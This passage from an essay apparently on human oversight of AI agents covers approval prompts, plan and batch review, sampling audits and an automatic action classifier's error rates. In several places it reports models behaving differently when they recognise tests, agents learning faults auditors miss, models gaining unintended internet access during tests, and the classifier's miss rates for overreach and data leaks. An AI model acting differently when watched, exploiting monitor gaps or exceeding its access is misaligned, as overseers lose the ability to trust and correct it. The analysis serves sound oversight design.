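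Users interrupted most often to supply missing technical context or corrections, which accounted for 32 percent of interruptions. Another 17 percent came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and some users simply had what they needed. Judging by these reasons, users don't seem to have been stopping many dangerous actions. A user can realistically watch a typical turn, which lasted about 45 seconds, but few will watch for 45 minutes, a length that only one turn in 1,000 exceeded.

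People who do watch can also miss errors. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, asked 12 employees of a large technology company to supervise an agent that uses a web browser. Ten of the 12 attempts at a question about the savings from annual aquarium passes ended with a wrong answer. During a pizza order, one participant believed an entry in the agent's log that it had added three items to the cart, although the cart contained only two. Another 12 people tried a redesigned display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. They found errors faster, but their accuracy didn't meaningfully improve, and they were more confident in the answers whose errors they had missed. The groups were small, but the result suggests that a review screen shouldn't be judged by how quickly people get through it.

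The agent can also stop on its own. Anthropic found that on the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. Its most common reason for stopping, at 35 percent of stops, was to offer a choice between approaches. Another 11 percent were to get approval or confirmation. A user can't choose between two approaches by clicking "yes" out of habit, so these questions probably get more thought than a routine prompt. But they appear only when the model treats something as unclear, so they don't protect against confident mistakes.

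## Approving a plan or a batch instead of each action

A developer can approve many of an agent's actions together instead of one at a time. In plan-level approval, the agent describes what it intends to do, and the developer accepts or rejects the plan before the agent acts. In batched approval, the agent does the work first, and the developer reviews the finished actions together before they take effect. For example, an agent may make 200 edits in a pull request, but the shared code doesn't change until somebody merges them.

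Batching requires a place to hold finished work until someone reviews it. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026), a framework for agents that operate a computer as a person would, recommends drafts, trial runs and staged execution wherever the task allows them. For example, an agent can save an email as a draft for later approval, which isn't possible with a phone call.

Both arrangements shrink the serial part of the job in Amdahl's formula. Take the earlier session of 200 actions, in which the agent works for ten seconds per action and the developer takes eight seconds to answer each prompt. Suppose a plan for the whole session takes five minutes to read. Suppose also that the developer can review finished actions in four seconds each, because they are easier to follow together. Leaving out any wait for the developer, the times are:

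| What the developer approves | Review time | Total now | Total if the agent is ten times faster | Maximum speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every action | 27 min | 60 min | 30 min | 2.25 times |
| The finished batch | 13 min | 47 min | 17 min | 3.5 times |
| The plan | 5 min | 38 min | 8 min | 7.7 times |

The time to read a plan depends on its length, so a plan for 2,000 similar actions might still take five minutes. Gustafson's reply to Amdahl works in this case because the amount of work can grow without adding to the review time. A batch of 2,000 actions, however, takes ten times as long to read as a batch of 200, unless the reviewer skips some. Batching mainly saves waiting, since the work stops for the developer once instead of 200 times. The agent can also start another job while a finished batch waits for review. With plan approval, the agent can't start a job until somebody approves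 the plan, but that wait is often short because the user has just given the instruction and is still at the screen.

A reviewer also catches different mistakes when approving a plan than when approving a finished batch. The plan can show that the agent has misunderstood the goal, but a later mistake, such as clicking the wrong date, is visible only in the batch. By then the agent may have to redo everything that depended on that date.

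### Why checks between steps disappear

A firm that lets AI do several steps in a row has to decide where a person should check the work. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a problem of minimising cost. In its model, a person can do a step by hand, have AI do it and check the result, or let AI pass its output straight to its next step. The paper calls a run of AI steps with a single check at the end an "AI chain".

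Their example is a data scientist whose job has five steps: defining the business question, finding the data, building the analysis, drafting a report and presenting the findings. The data scientist does the first and last steps by hand. AI does the three in between, and the data scientist checks only the report. If the report is wrong, the AI tries the whole chain again, so the expected human time is

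human time = t / (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₘ)

where t is the time to prompt the AI and check its final output once, and each q is the chance that the AI gets one of the m steps right. The check is a fixed cost of the chain. Adding a step to the chain lowers the chance of success but doesn't add a check.

Suppose that prompting and checking take 12 minutes per attempt, whether the AI does one step or all three, and that the AI gets each step right 90 percent of the time. The data scientist could do the analysis by hand in ten minutes, while the other two steps would take an hour each. Considered alone, the analysis is faster by hand, because having AI do it would take 12/0.9, or 13.3 minutes. But the data scientist would then have to check the AI's data before the analysis and its report afterwards, which brings the total to 36.7 minutes. If AI does all three steps, the total is 12/0.9³, or 16.5 minutes.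 Having AI do all three is faster as long as it gets the analysis right more than about 40 percent of the time.

The model therefore predicts that firms will remove human steps from the middle of a workflow even where a person does those steps better. The change can be abrupt. In one of the paper's examples, a specialist does the first of two steps by hand, and the total cost falls slowly to about 12.5 units as the AI's quality rises to 0.77 on a scale from 0 to 1. Above that level, letting AI do both steps with one check at the end is cheaper, and the cost drops to 2 as quality approaches 1. A firm could keep a checkpoint through years of progress in AI and then remove it after a small improvement.

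This is the competition argument with the pressure coming from labour cost. A serious weakness is that the model assumes the final check catches every mistake in the chain and takes the same time however long the chain is. If the AI used last year's data, the report may still look sensible. If the data scientist notices only half of the mistakes in the data but all of the others, about one accepted report in 19 uses wrong data. If such a report leads the firm to open a shop in the wrong town, the loss would outweigh the 20 minutes saved on each report.

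Demirer and colleagues tested the model on a database of about 18,000 tasks in 872 American occupations. They used records of conversations with Anthropic's Claude to see which tasks people gave to AI, and had a language model put each occupation's tasks in order. Three patterns fit the theory:

- Tasks done with AI sit next to each other more often than chance would produce. The average run was 1.45 tasks long, longer than in practically all of 1,000 random reshufflings.
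- Occupations whose AI-suitable tasks are scattered use AI for fewer of them. This held clearly only with a broad definition of which tasks suit AI.
- When similar tasks appear in different occupations, each immediate neighbour done with AI raises the chance that people use AI for the task by four or five percentage points.

The evidence on checkpoints is weak. The analysis counts a task as done by AI whether or not a person reviewed the output, so it can't show that anybody removed a check. An average run of 1.45 tasks also means many "chains" consist of a single task. Neighbouring tasks tend to be similar, so someone who drafts a press release with Claude may draft the speech with it for the same reason. The paper makes no causal claim, and the data cover only one company's AI.

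### How many actions to review at once

Reviewing an agent's work less often saves time but lets the agent build on its mistakes for longer. Suppose each review takes C minutes, the agent gets a fraction e of its actions wrong, and redoing an action takes k minutes. If the reviewer checks after every n actions, review takes C/n minutes per action.

Errors cost more as n grows. When the agent makes a mistake, it has to redo that action and everything after it up to the next review. The mistake falls in the middle of the batch on average, so about n/2 actions need redoing, at a cost of kn/2. With e errors per action, that adds ekn/2 to the cost of each action:

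cost per action = C/n + ekn/2

The first term falls as n rises and the second grows. The sum is lowest where the two are equal, which gives

n = √(2C/(ek))

If a review takes 10 minutes, the agent errs in 1 percent of its actions and redoing an action takes a minute, the best interval between reviews is about 45 actions. Review and rework then take 0.45 minutes per action, compared with 10 minutes if each action gets its own full review. The exact interval matters little, since reviewing after every 20 actions or every 100 takes 0.6 minutes per action, about a third more than the minimum. The formula is approximate and works best when a batch rarely contains more than one error.

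Because of the square root, an agent that makes a tenth as many errors needs review only about a third as often. The same holds if redoing work becomes ten times faster. This weakens Amdahl's result, which assumes that the review time stays fixed. If the agent becomes 100 times faster, the whole job speeds up about 6 times when the reviewer still checks the work after every 45 actions, and 26 times when the reviewer extends the interval to 447 actions. In both cases, a person still reviews all the work.

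That gain depends on reviewing 447 actions taking no longer than reviewing 45, which is seldom true. Suppose instead that a review takes two minutes to start, plus 12 seconds for each action in the batch. The best interval is then 20 actions, because only the two minutes can be spread over a larger batch. The 12 seconds per action remain whatever the interval, so Amdahl's law again limits the speedup, and even an infinitely fast agent would make the job only seven times faster.

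The formula fails for irreversible actions, because nobody can redo them. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* therefore combines a preview of the plan with a separate confirmation whenever the next action is irreversible, ambiguous or outside the usual scope. In the session of 200 actions, a person might approve one plan and answer three confirmation prompts.

An experiment in *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) supports the basic trade-off. In it, 48 people supervised a simulated agent that filled shopping carts, edited images and played a cooking game, in tasks of 8 to 16 steps. The agent got between 87.5 and 93 percent of steps right. Tasks took 265 seconds on average with a single check at the end, and 229 seconds, or 13.5 percent less, with intermediate checks placed by a more detailed model than the formula above.

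The saving came almost entirely from early errors, where intermediate checks cut the time by about 29 percent. The checks made little difference to the time when errors came in the middle, and added 4.5 percent when they came late. Each intermediate check was also 38 percent shorter than a check at the end, because people had only the latest steps to look at, so reviews took longer when the batch was larger.

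These agents were much less reliable than many current ones. In a simulation of a 16-step task, Zhou and colleagues found that an agent that gets at most 70 percent of steps right needs a check after nearly every step, while a single check at the end is best for one that gets 99 percent right. The square-root formula gives a similar result. With their timings, the interval at 99 percent is about 12 steps, and a 16-step task takes less time with one check than with two. Saving time is therefore reason enough to use fewer checkpoints as agents improve, even without competition between firms.

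The square-root formula spaces reviews evenly because it assumes that every review takes the same amount of time. *Nonuniformity Principle in Human-AI Coworking* (Luo and Ding, 2026) considers work such as a report or a website, where later reviews take longer because the reviewer rereads the whole draft each time. It proves that, for a fixed number of such reviews, the gaps between them should never get shorter as the work goes on. If reviewing takes negligible time, the gaps should be nearly equal. If review time rises steeply enough as the draft grows, all the reviews should come at the very start.

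The proof assumes that the agent drifts further from what the person wants the longer it works alone, and that a review resets this drift equally well at any stage. Luo and Ding also ran two experiments in which an agent worked in ten stages with three reviews. In the first, it wrote the survey of earlier research for 40 scientific papers. In the second, it built ten web pages. Other AI models scored the results from 1 to 10:

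| Reviews after stages | Score, surveys | Text read, surveys (tokens) | Score, web pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.93 | 0 | 4.36 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 4.86 | 511 | 6.21 |
| 1, 3, 6 | 4.94 | 819 | 7.74 |
| 1, 4, 9 | 5.06 | 1,122 | 7.04 |
| 2, 5, 8 | 5.01 | 1,180 | 7.56 |
| 7, 8, 9 | 5.05 | 1,797 | 6.58 |

Having some review helps a lot, but spacing the reviews unevenly adds little. The best uneven schedule beat the schedule closest to even spacing (2, 5, 8) by 0.05 points in one experiment and 0.18 in the other, both within the margin of error. Early review more clearly reduces the amount of reading. The "human" reviewers were also language models, which had the right answer or a full description of it and never got tired. A real client who changes their mind halfway through would need later reviews too.

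Spacing reviews evenly is a reasonable default for most software work, because the reviewer can review just the changes since the last review. If the reviewer has to reread a document from the start each time, it makes sense to review early and then less often. Plan approval puts a review even earlier, before the first action, when there is no work to redo.

### Whether people read the plans

According to Anthropic, users of Claude Code reject 39 percent of its plans but only 3 percent of its requests for single actions. The two rates are not strictly comparable, because a plan covers many actions and a user who objects to one of them may reject the whole plan. If a plan contains 16 actions and the user has a 3 percent chance of objecting to each, independently of the others, the user will reject 39 percent of plans without examining each action any more closely. People may also reject a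 plan for reasons unrelated to danger, such as preferring a different design. Rejecting a plan also wastes little work, because the agent hasn't started carrying it out. Anthropic doesn't explain how it counts rejections, so the 39 percent may include users who only wanted a small change.

Still, the figure suggests that the planning stage is a good time to ask for a decision. As with dangerous commands, measuring how many bad plans people catch requires giving them plans with known flaws.

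*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 248 people recruited online. An AI assistant wrote a plan for each of six everyday tasks and then carried it out in a simulation. The plans for setting an alarm, booking flights and arranging a trip were correct. The plans for exchanging currency, paying off a credit card and booking a television repair had flaws. Some participants could edit the plans, some could correct the assistant during execution, some could do both, and some could do neither.

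Most people trusted the plans whether or not they were flawed, much as users approve nearly every permission prompt. Among those who couldn't edit the plans, only 3 to 21 percent distrusted the flawed ones, depending on the task and group, while 81 to 97 percent trusted the correct ones.

Letting people edit the plans lowered the average quality from 3.8 to between 3.6 and 3.7 on a five-point scale, because editors damaged correct plans more than they improved flawed ones. Editing did help with the currency exchange, where the plan had put two transactions into one step and the assistant could carry out only one action per step. The share of people who got the right result rose from zero to between 10 and 13 percent. As with finished drafts, a firm can let people reject a plan without letting them rewrite it.

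Approving a correct plan and then leaving doesn't guarantee a correct result. In the trip example, the plan was correct, but the assistant often chose the wrong itinerary when it carried the plan out. It got 3 to 6 percent of the trips right when it worked unsupervised, and 22 to 23 percent when people could correct it at each step.

Some conditions of the experiment were unfavorable to plan approval. The assistant ran on GPT-3.5, which is now very old, and its plans used a format whose rules participants had just learned. A developer reading a plan to change their own code knows far more about it than the participants knew about these plans. But the participants had a small financial incentive to get the plans right, and they knew that plans were part of the task.

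A sensible plan can make a bad result harder to notice. In studies of a web-browsing agent by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, people who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent had followed a reasonable process. People using the three experimental displays found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the process and the most with a display that compared the answer with the task's requirements. Somebody who approved a plan should therefore check the result against the original request, not the plan.

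Another way to approve actions in advance is to write rules for them. In Yan's experiment, one group set four rules before the simulated day began, and the software used them to allow, block or refer each action. Among the first 94 participants, this group stopped 25 percentage points less of the assistant's overreach than people who approved every action. The group had only 16 people, and the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 10 to 40 points, but the direction of the difference is clear. People writing rules can't easily foresee a purchase like a $25 lounge pass, whereas a plan that lists the pass lets the user refuse it.

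*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes an arrangement at Amazon Web Services in which agents ask for a yes or no in straightforward cases and hand control back to a person when someone needs to change details or add information. Such a system keeps the plan short and asks about the uncertain parts separately, but it depends on the agent or its designer identifying those parts.

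### Batches that nobody reads

Batch approval works well if the reviewer has a check that covers every item. A payroll manager who approves 500 salaries can compare the total with last month's and read the eight that changed. The other 492 need no separate attention because somebody checked them before and they have not changed. However, if every item needs its own judgement, approving the whole batch with one click amounts to not reviewing it.

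The best-known example is the American health insurer Cigna. In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on an internal system called PxDx, which compared the procedure on each claim with a list of diagnoses for which Cigna would pay. If the two didn't match, the system marked the claim for denial, and a company doctor signed off on these in batches. According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One doctor denied about 60,000 in a month. Former employees told the reporters that the doctors did not open the patients' files, and one described selecting 50 denials and submitting them in ten seconds.

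Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete, and said PxDx was a simple sorting tool that didn't use artificial intelligence and sped up payment for common, relatively inexpensive tests. It also pointed out that the review took place after treatment, so it didn't stop anybody from receiving care. That answers the charge that patients went untreated, but some of them did receive a bill. Cigna's reply also doesn't explain why doctors had to sign, since claims that could be decided by matching codes didn't need a doctor and 1.2 seconds was too short for medical judgement on any others.

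Cigna's system mainly saved review labour, rather than time spent waiting for approval. The patients had already had their tests, so a denial could have waited a week without harming anyone's health. Reviewing 300,000 claims takes 100 hours at 1.2 seconds each, but would take 25,000 hours at five minutes each, or the full-time work of about 75 doctors for two months. The system gave the doctors no reason to read anything, which is enough to explain the result without approval fatigue.

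The cost of mistakes also fell on other people. In the spacing formula, whoever chooses the interval also bears the loss from rework. When Cigna wrongly denied a claim, the patient or the clinic lost the money, and Cigna kept it unless somebody appealed. Cigna expected only about 5 percent of patients to appeal denials of one medical test it considered adding to the system. An insurer in that position has little reason to pay for a better review, whether or not it has competitors.

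California has since made such a review harder to justify. Its Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, forbids insurers to let software deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed physician or another qualified professional must decide whether care is medically necessary, after considering the treating clinician's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. The law covers any algorithm or software tool, so an insurer could not avoid it by arguing that its system isn't AI.

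The law specifies what the reviewer must consider but not how long to spend. This is sensible because a clear case may need only a minute, but it makes violations hard to prove without records of which files the doctor opened. An insurer might also argue that a mismatch of codes is a billing matter and not a question of medical necessity. And many Americans have coverage that their employer funds directly, which federal law largely exempts from state insurance rules.

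The law restricts insurers' use of software to deny care but lets them use it to approve care. Insurers therefore pay for human review of the decisions that can hurt a patient. If a doctor costs $150 an hour and a proper review takes five minutes, each denial costs $12.50 in labour, and the cheapest way for an insurer to shorten the review queue is to pay the small claims.

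## Reviewing a sample of the work afterwards

Unlike batch review, sampled review lets the agent's work take effect immediately, and a person checks a selected share later. This answers the Amdahl argument most directly, because review no longer takes up any of the job's time. In the earlier 60-minute job with 6 minutes of review, AI that is 100 times faster finishes in 0.54 minutes instead of 6.54. Reviewing 3 percent of such jobs later cuts the reviewer's time from 6 minutes per job to an average of about 11 seconds.

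The saving could be large where agents spend most of their time waiting. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's estimate that Claude sessions spend around 80 percent of their time waiting for human input. If all of that waiting were for approvals, removing them would make the sessions five times as fast. But some of it must be for instructions and answers that the agent would still need.

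The price is that faults take effect too, including the ones that the reviewer later finds.

### Measuring faults and catching them

Suppose an online shop's agent pays 10,000 refunds a day, and 100 of them are wrong. A person takes a minute to review one, so reviewing them all would take 167 hours a day, the work of 21 people. A single reviewer who checks 300 refunds at random needs five hours and finds about three of the 100 mistakes.

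If a share p of the items is faulty, the chance that n randomly chosen items are all sound is (1 − p)^n. For a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one fault, this has to fall to 5 percent, so

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

The approximation works because ln 0.05 is about −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small.

| Fault rate | Faults per day in 10,000 refunds | Reviews needed for a 95% chance of seeing a fault | Chance that 300 reviews include a fault |
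|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 299 | 95% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 2,995 | 26% |
| 0.01% | 1 | 29,956 | 3% |

The same rule limits what we can conclude from a clean sample. *AutoAnalysis* (2026) describes a set of AI agents that collect and combine research results. An auditing agent checked the figures taken from 30 papers and found no incorrect mean, standard deviation or sample size. That is reassuring, but a sample of 30 could still be free of errors even if almost one paper in ten contained one.

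The formula also assumes that the reviewer recognises every fault. A reviewer who recognises only a share s of them needs to check about 3/(p × s) items. With a fault rate of 1 percent and the 13.6 percent catch rate from the experiment with permission prompts, that is about 2,200 items instead of 299.

Sampling is a good way to measure how often an agent goes wrong. If a reviewer finds three faults in 300 refunds, the fault rate is between 0.2 and 2.9 percent, with 95 percent confidence. Finding 15 faults in a week's 1,500 reviews narrows the range to between 0.6 and 1.6 percent. The precision depends almost entirely on how many refunds the reviewer checks, not on how many the agent pays. If the agent starts paying a million refunds a day, 300 reviews measure its fault rate just as well, but they catch three faults out of 10,000 instead of three out of 100. As agents speed up, a firm can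 therefore keep measuring their fault rate with the same number of reviews, but the share of faults it catches shrinks towards zero.

An estimate also depends on what counts as an error. *One note in three* (2026) examined notes that three AI products wrote from medical consultations. The share of notes flagged for errors ranged from 28 to 97 percent depending only on the standard of review. An organization has to keep the standard fixed to tell whether its agent is getting worse.

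Random reviews may cost more than they save by catching faults. If the reviewer earns $30 an hour, a one-minute review costs 50 cents. If reversing a wrong refund saves $25, the average review saves 25 cents at a fault rate of 1 percent. Above 2 percent, the average review saves more than it costs, and the shop should review everything. In Lijo's test of AI reviewers, almost every review checked either nothing or everything. The reviewers switched from one to the other near an error rate of 4.5 percent, where checking everything broke even.

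The sample is still useful because the shop can use it to determine whether its agent's fault rate is above or below the 2 percent threshold. One day's sample is too small for this, but a week's is enough. The daily reviews cost $150 and save $75, so the shop pays a net $75 a day for the information. If a software update raised the fault rate to 10 percent, wrong refunds would cost $25,000 a day, and the reviewer would find about 30 of them in the first day's sample.

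### Accepting or rejecting a whole lot

Factories faced a similar problem a century ago. *A Method of Sampling Inspection* (Dodge and Romig, 1929) showed how a buyer could get definite protection against bad goods with as little inspection as possible. In acceptance sampling, an inspector takes a random sample from a lot, such as a shipment of parts, and accepts or rejects the whole lot based on the result. *What is Acceptance Sampling?*, in the statistics handbook of NIST, the American standards agency, gives the example of bullets in the Second World War. Testing a bullet uses it up, so testing every bullet would have left none to fire.

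Suppose the shop holds each day's 10,000 refunds until the evening. A reviewer checks 300 of them and releases the whole lot if at most one is wrong. Otherwise, the team reviews every refund and corrects the mistakes.

| Fault rate | Lots that pass | Average number of refunds reviewed per day |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 96% | 660 |
| 1% | 20% | 8,100 |
| 2% | 2% | 9,800 |

If the reviewers recognise every fault, this rule keeps the average share of outgoing refunds that are wrong to at most about 0.27 percent, however bad the agent is. A bad agent fails the test nearly every day, so people review nearly all its work, while a good agent passes with little review.

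This protects far better than checking 3 percent of refunds after payment, but customers have to wait until the evening, or longer if the lot fails. Acceptance sampling is therefore closer to batched approval, except that the reviewer reads only a sample of each batch. Its purpose is to decide whether to accept the lot rather than to estimate the lot's quality, according to *Acceptance sampling* in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics.

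A shop that has already paid the refunds can't reject the lot, but after a bad sample it can try to reverse the wrong payments, and it can require approval for every refund until somebody has fixed the agent. Deciding beforehand how bad a sample must be to trigger these steps makes it harder for a manager under pressure to explain away a bad week.

Inspectors can also save work by stopping early. *Single Sampling and Double Sampling Inspection Tables* (Dodge and Romig, 1941) includes plans in which the inspector takes a second sample only if the first is inconclusive. *Human-AI-Powered Hypothesis Testing* (Ham, 2026) extends this idea to AI output. An AI model scores some items, a person verifies a selection of them, and the review ends once there is enough evidence for a decision. In simulations, this saved the most work when the AI scores and human checks were both informative.

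### Looking where faults are likely

Customs officers and tax inspectors put most of their effort into cases that look suspicious. Suppose 500 of the 10,000 refunds are unusually large or go to new customers, and half of the 100 mistakes are among them. A reviewer who takes all 300 items from this group finds about 30 mistakes, compared with about three in a random sample of the same size.

But the reviewer then learns nothing about the other 9,500 refunds, which contain 50 mistakes. If fraudsters switch to small refunds for old customers, nobody will notice. The shop could review 200 refunds from the risky group and 100 from the rest, which would still find about 20 mistakes. US tax authorities also audit some returns at random, to keep their risk scores accurate.

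*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated this choice for SNAP, the American food-aid programme. People reviewed either only the cases that AI had flagged or a mix of flagged and ordinary cases. When the AI flagged 60 percent of the errors it could detect, 17 jurisdictions reached the study's target with flagged cases alone and 25 with the mix. The AI could not detect some kinds of error, so people would still have needed to review ordinary cases even if it had flagged more of the errors it could detect.

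### How much review AI systems needed in tests

An AI system's confidence can help people choose what to review. The earlier comparison of two systems with nearly equal accuracy comes from *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which tested 16 systems on 750 questions about hospital records, such as whether an intensive-care patient had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each system gave a verdict and its confidence in that verdict. Verdicts below a confidence threshold would go to a clinician. The researchers chose the thresholds using half of the cases, then used the other half to test, with 95 percent statistical confidence, whether at least 76 percent of the final verdicts would be right.

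GPT-5.4 was right 72.8 percent of the time on its own and needed review of 39.2 percent of cases. Claude Sonnet 5 was right 72.5 percent of the time but needed review of only 29.6 percent, because its confidence was a better guide to its mistakes. Given one right and one wrong verdict, it was more confident in the right one about 68 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for GPT-5.4. Across the 16 systems, how well confidence distinguished right verdicts from wrong ones was almost unrelated to accuracy.

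No clinician actually reviewed anything in this comparison. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that human review would give the right verdict 90 percent of the time, and calculated

reliability = accepted share × accuracy of accepted verdicts + reviewed share × 0.9

For Sonnet 5 the result was 85.6 percent, well above the target. People picking cases at random would have had to review roughly 75 percent of them to do as well. But the formula implies that about 16 percent of the verdicts nobody reviewed were wrong, an error rate few hospitals would accept for treatment decisions.

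The ten-point gap between the two systems is also less precise than it looks. Some systems use only a few levels of confidence, so the nearest available threshold may send far more cases to review than necessary. Review was needed for 61.9 percent of Qwen-3.7-Plus's cases and 33.9 percent of MiniMax-M3's, although the two were equally accurate and Qwen's confidence better predicted which answers were correct.

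*The Checking Problem* (Ahuja, 2026) set a stricter target for six kinds of document work in financial services, allowing at most 1 percent of the output to be wrong after review. If a tool stated no confidence, people had to check everything, because they had no basis for choosing what to check. If it cited its sources and stated its confidence, they had to check 49 percent, although 3 of 20 configurations then missed the target. A real firm could choose what to check by payment size or document type, so 100 percent is probably too pessimistic for a tool that states no confidence. For summaries of long documents, though, stated confidence was hardly better than chance at separating right claims from wrong ones.

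These shares are much larger than the 3 percent in the refund example, because catching most faults takes far more review than measuring their rate. A firm can instead use expert review to decide which work may go out unreviewed. Cho and Sun (2026), in *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows*, had one AI model answer questions about financial reports and another score the answers. Experts judged trial answers, and their judgements determined the score an answer needed to be released without review. As these judgements accumulated, the share of answers released rose from 2.5 to 24.17 percent. About 1.2 percent of the released answers were wrong, well within the 5 percent limit.

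The number of judgements needed is inversely proportional to the square of the gap between the permitted error rate and the actual one. With a limit of 5 percent, an AI that errs 4 percent of the time needs roughly four times as many judgements as one that errs 3 percent of the time. The guarantee also holds only if both models stay the same, so an organisation that installs a new version has to start collecting judgements again. Even with all the available judgements, about three quarters of the questions went to experts.

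### Auditing agents instead of people

Tax audits also affect people who are never audited. If a taxpayer hides $1,000 of tax and has a 3 percent chance of being audited, the fine would have to be about $32,000 to cancel out the average gain from cheating. Real fines are usually much smaller, so honesty, embarrassment and employers' reports to the tax office presumably account for much of why people pay their taxes.

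The prospect of an audit deters mainly the people responsible for a software agent, because the agent itself pays no fine and has no reputation to protect. A supplier whose contract penalizes each fault has a reason to improve its agent, as does a developer who must answer for the agent's work. Developers can also train the agent on audit results. This may reduce the faults that auditors find, but it may also teach the agent to produce faults that auditors overlook.

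Random audits do have an advantage over tests. Pistillo and colleagues point out that AI models increasingly recognise tests and behave differently in them. If a reviewer chooses real work at random after the agent has finished it, the agent can't know while working which actions will be reviewed. A reviewer who always reads the first 300 refunds of the day gives up this advantage. The agent must also be unable to alter the records. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) recommends that ordinary software keep the records of trading agents, so that auditors don't have to rely on an AI's account of what happened.

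The sampling formula has to be used with care because an agent's actions depend on one another. Wang and colleagues used an AI model to trace the faults in 95 failed runs, and found that the typical fault entered about 18 percent of the way through and had its visible effect much later. The exact figures are uncertain because a model did the tracing, but a reviewer who reads one action from the middle of a run may well see nothing wrong.

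Suppose 10,000 actions come from 200 sessions of 50 actions each, and two of the sessions go wrong. A reviewer who reads six whole sessions, or 300 actions, has a 6 percent chance of reading a bad one. For a 95 percent chance of seeing a problem that affects 1 percent of sessions, the reviewer must read 299 sessions, or about 15,000 actions.

On the other hand, agents that run the same model with the same instructions tend to repeat the same mistakes. Once the reviewer finds a wrong refund and its cause, the shop can search its whole log for others like it, whereas a factory would usually have to inspect the remaining parts again.

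### Rare faults and large losses

If a reviewer checks a random share f of the work and recognises every fault, an average of 1/f faults occur before one appears in the sample, counting that one. At 3 percent, that is about 33 faults, whether they occur every hour or every month. The shop loses about $830 before it learns of the problem if each fault costs $25, and about $33 million if each costs $1 million.

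Sampled review works best when faults are common, each does little harm, and somebody can repair that harm. Restoring a backup may not be enough. In 56 of the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, the fault was in a plan or policy that the agent would have followed again. The reviewer also has to work quickly enough to stop the damage from spreading, so a weekly sample is of little use if a wrong price reaches every customer on Monday.

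One rare, very large loss meets none of these conditions. The 100 wrong refunds cost the shop $2,500 a day. Suppose the agent also pays suppliers, and once in 1,000 days it sends $2.5 million to a fraudster. The average daily loss is the same, but before that payment the reviewer will have read about 300,000 actions without seeing this fault. The sample has a 97 percent chance of missing the payment when it happens, and finding it may not bring the money back. For a 95 percent chance of seeing a fault that occurs once in 10 million actions, the reviewer would have to check 30 million, which takes about 270 years at 300 a day.

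AI companies have looked for faults even rarer than this. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, mostly with automatic scans, after its models had gained unintended internet access during cybersecurity tests and affected outside parties. The search found the four incidents the company already knew about, one of which happened in January but went unnoticed until August. A random sample would have needed about 250 million transcripts to have a 95 percent chance of including at least one of the four.

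According to Pistillo and colleagues, people at Anthropic review about 50 transcripts a week out of roughly 100,000 that automatic monitors flag. They therefore see at most about one in a million of all transcripts. This small share wouldn't matter for measuring a common fault, because precision depends on the number reviewed. But even 50 transcripts chosen at random would be likely to reveal only faults that occur in more than about 6 percent of all transcripts. And because the reviewed transcripts are chosen from flagged ones, they can't be used to measure a fault's overall rate.

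The shop can protect itself against the fraudulent payment with less work by requiring a person to approve payments to suppliers. If there are 20 a day and each takes five minutes to check, one person can check them all in under two hours, before the shop sends the money. Refunds can still go out without waiting.

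## Automatic checks in place of a human reviewer

A person can approve 20 supplier payments a day, but not the thousands of commands that a company's coding agents may run. Software can check every action before it takes effect. Some checks use AI models, which are usually right, while a proof checker can establish that reasoning is valid. Either way, people still have to decide what counts as acceptable.

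### Models that approve an agent's actions

In Claude Code's auto mode, an AI model answers most of the permission prompts that used to go to the user. Anthropic describes the steps:

1. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading or searching files, run immediately. So do edits inside the project folder, because the user can review and undo them later.
2. For most other actions, a classifier makes a quick yes-or-no decision. Its instructions tell it to lean towards blocking.
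3. If the quick decision is to block, the classifier considers the action again, this time reasoning before it answers.
4. If it still blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software stops the agent and asks the user.

The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, so a persuasive explanation can't influence the decision. In March 2026 Anthropic published these error rates:

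| Test | Quick decision alone | With the second look |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Overreaching actions allowed (52 real actions) | 6.6% | 17% |
| Data leaks allowed (1,000 artificial attempts) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

In a session of 200 harmless actions, the second look cuts the average number of false alarms from 17 to less than one, but it also lets through more of the actions that the classifier should block. The 17 percent miss rate comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 percent.

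A company could instead have a person review the actions that the quick decision flags. To match the model, that person would have to stop about 89 percent of the overreaching ones. Even if one action in 1,000 were dangerous, only about one flagged action in 90 would be, so the person would still see mostly false alarms. The 1,053 paid testers in Anthropic's later experiment refused 13.6 percent of dangerous commands, which suggests few people would reach 89 percent.

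In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" has not clearly agreed to let the agent overwrite the code's shared history. Users of auto mode therefore have more reason to word their instructions carefully, though they have fewer prompts to answer. Somebody also has to specify which servers and code repositories the company trusts, because by default the software trusts only the repository the agent is working in.

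Automatic checks can save a lot of time. With an agent ten times faster than in the earlier session of 200 prompts, the work would take just over three minutes instead of 30, plus the classifier's running time. Vorwerck (2026) reports in *Running auto mode in production* that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under the old default.

Anthropic also says that business customers who adopted auto mode ship about 25 percent more pull requests. This is only a correlation. Developers who run agents all day have the most to gain from auto mode, and they would probably have shipped more than their colleagues anyway.

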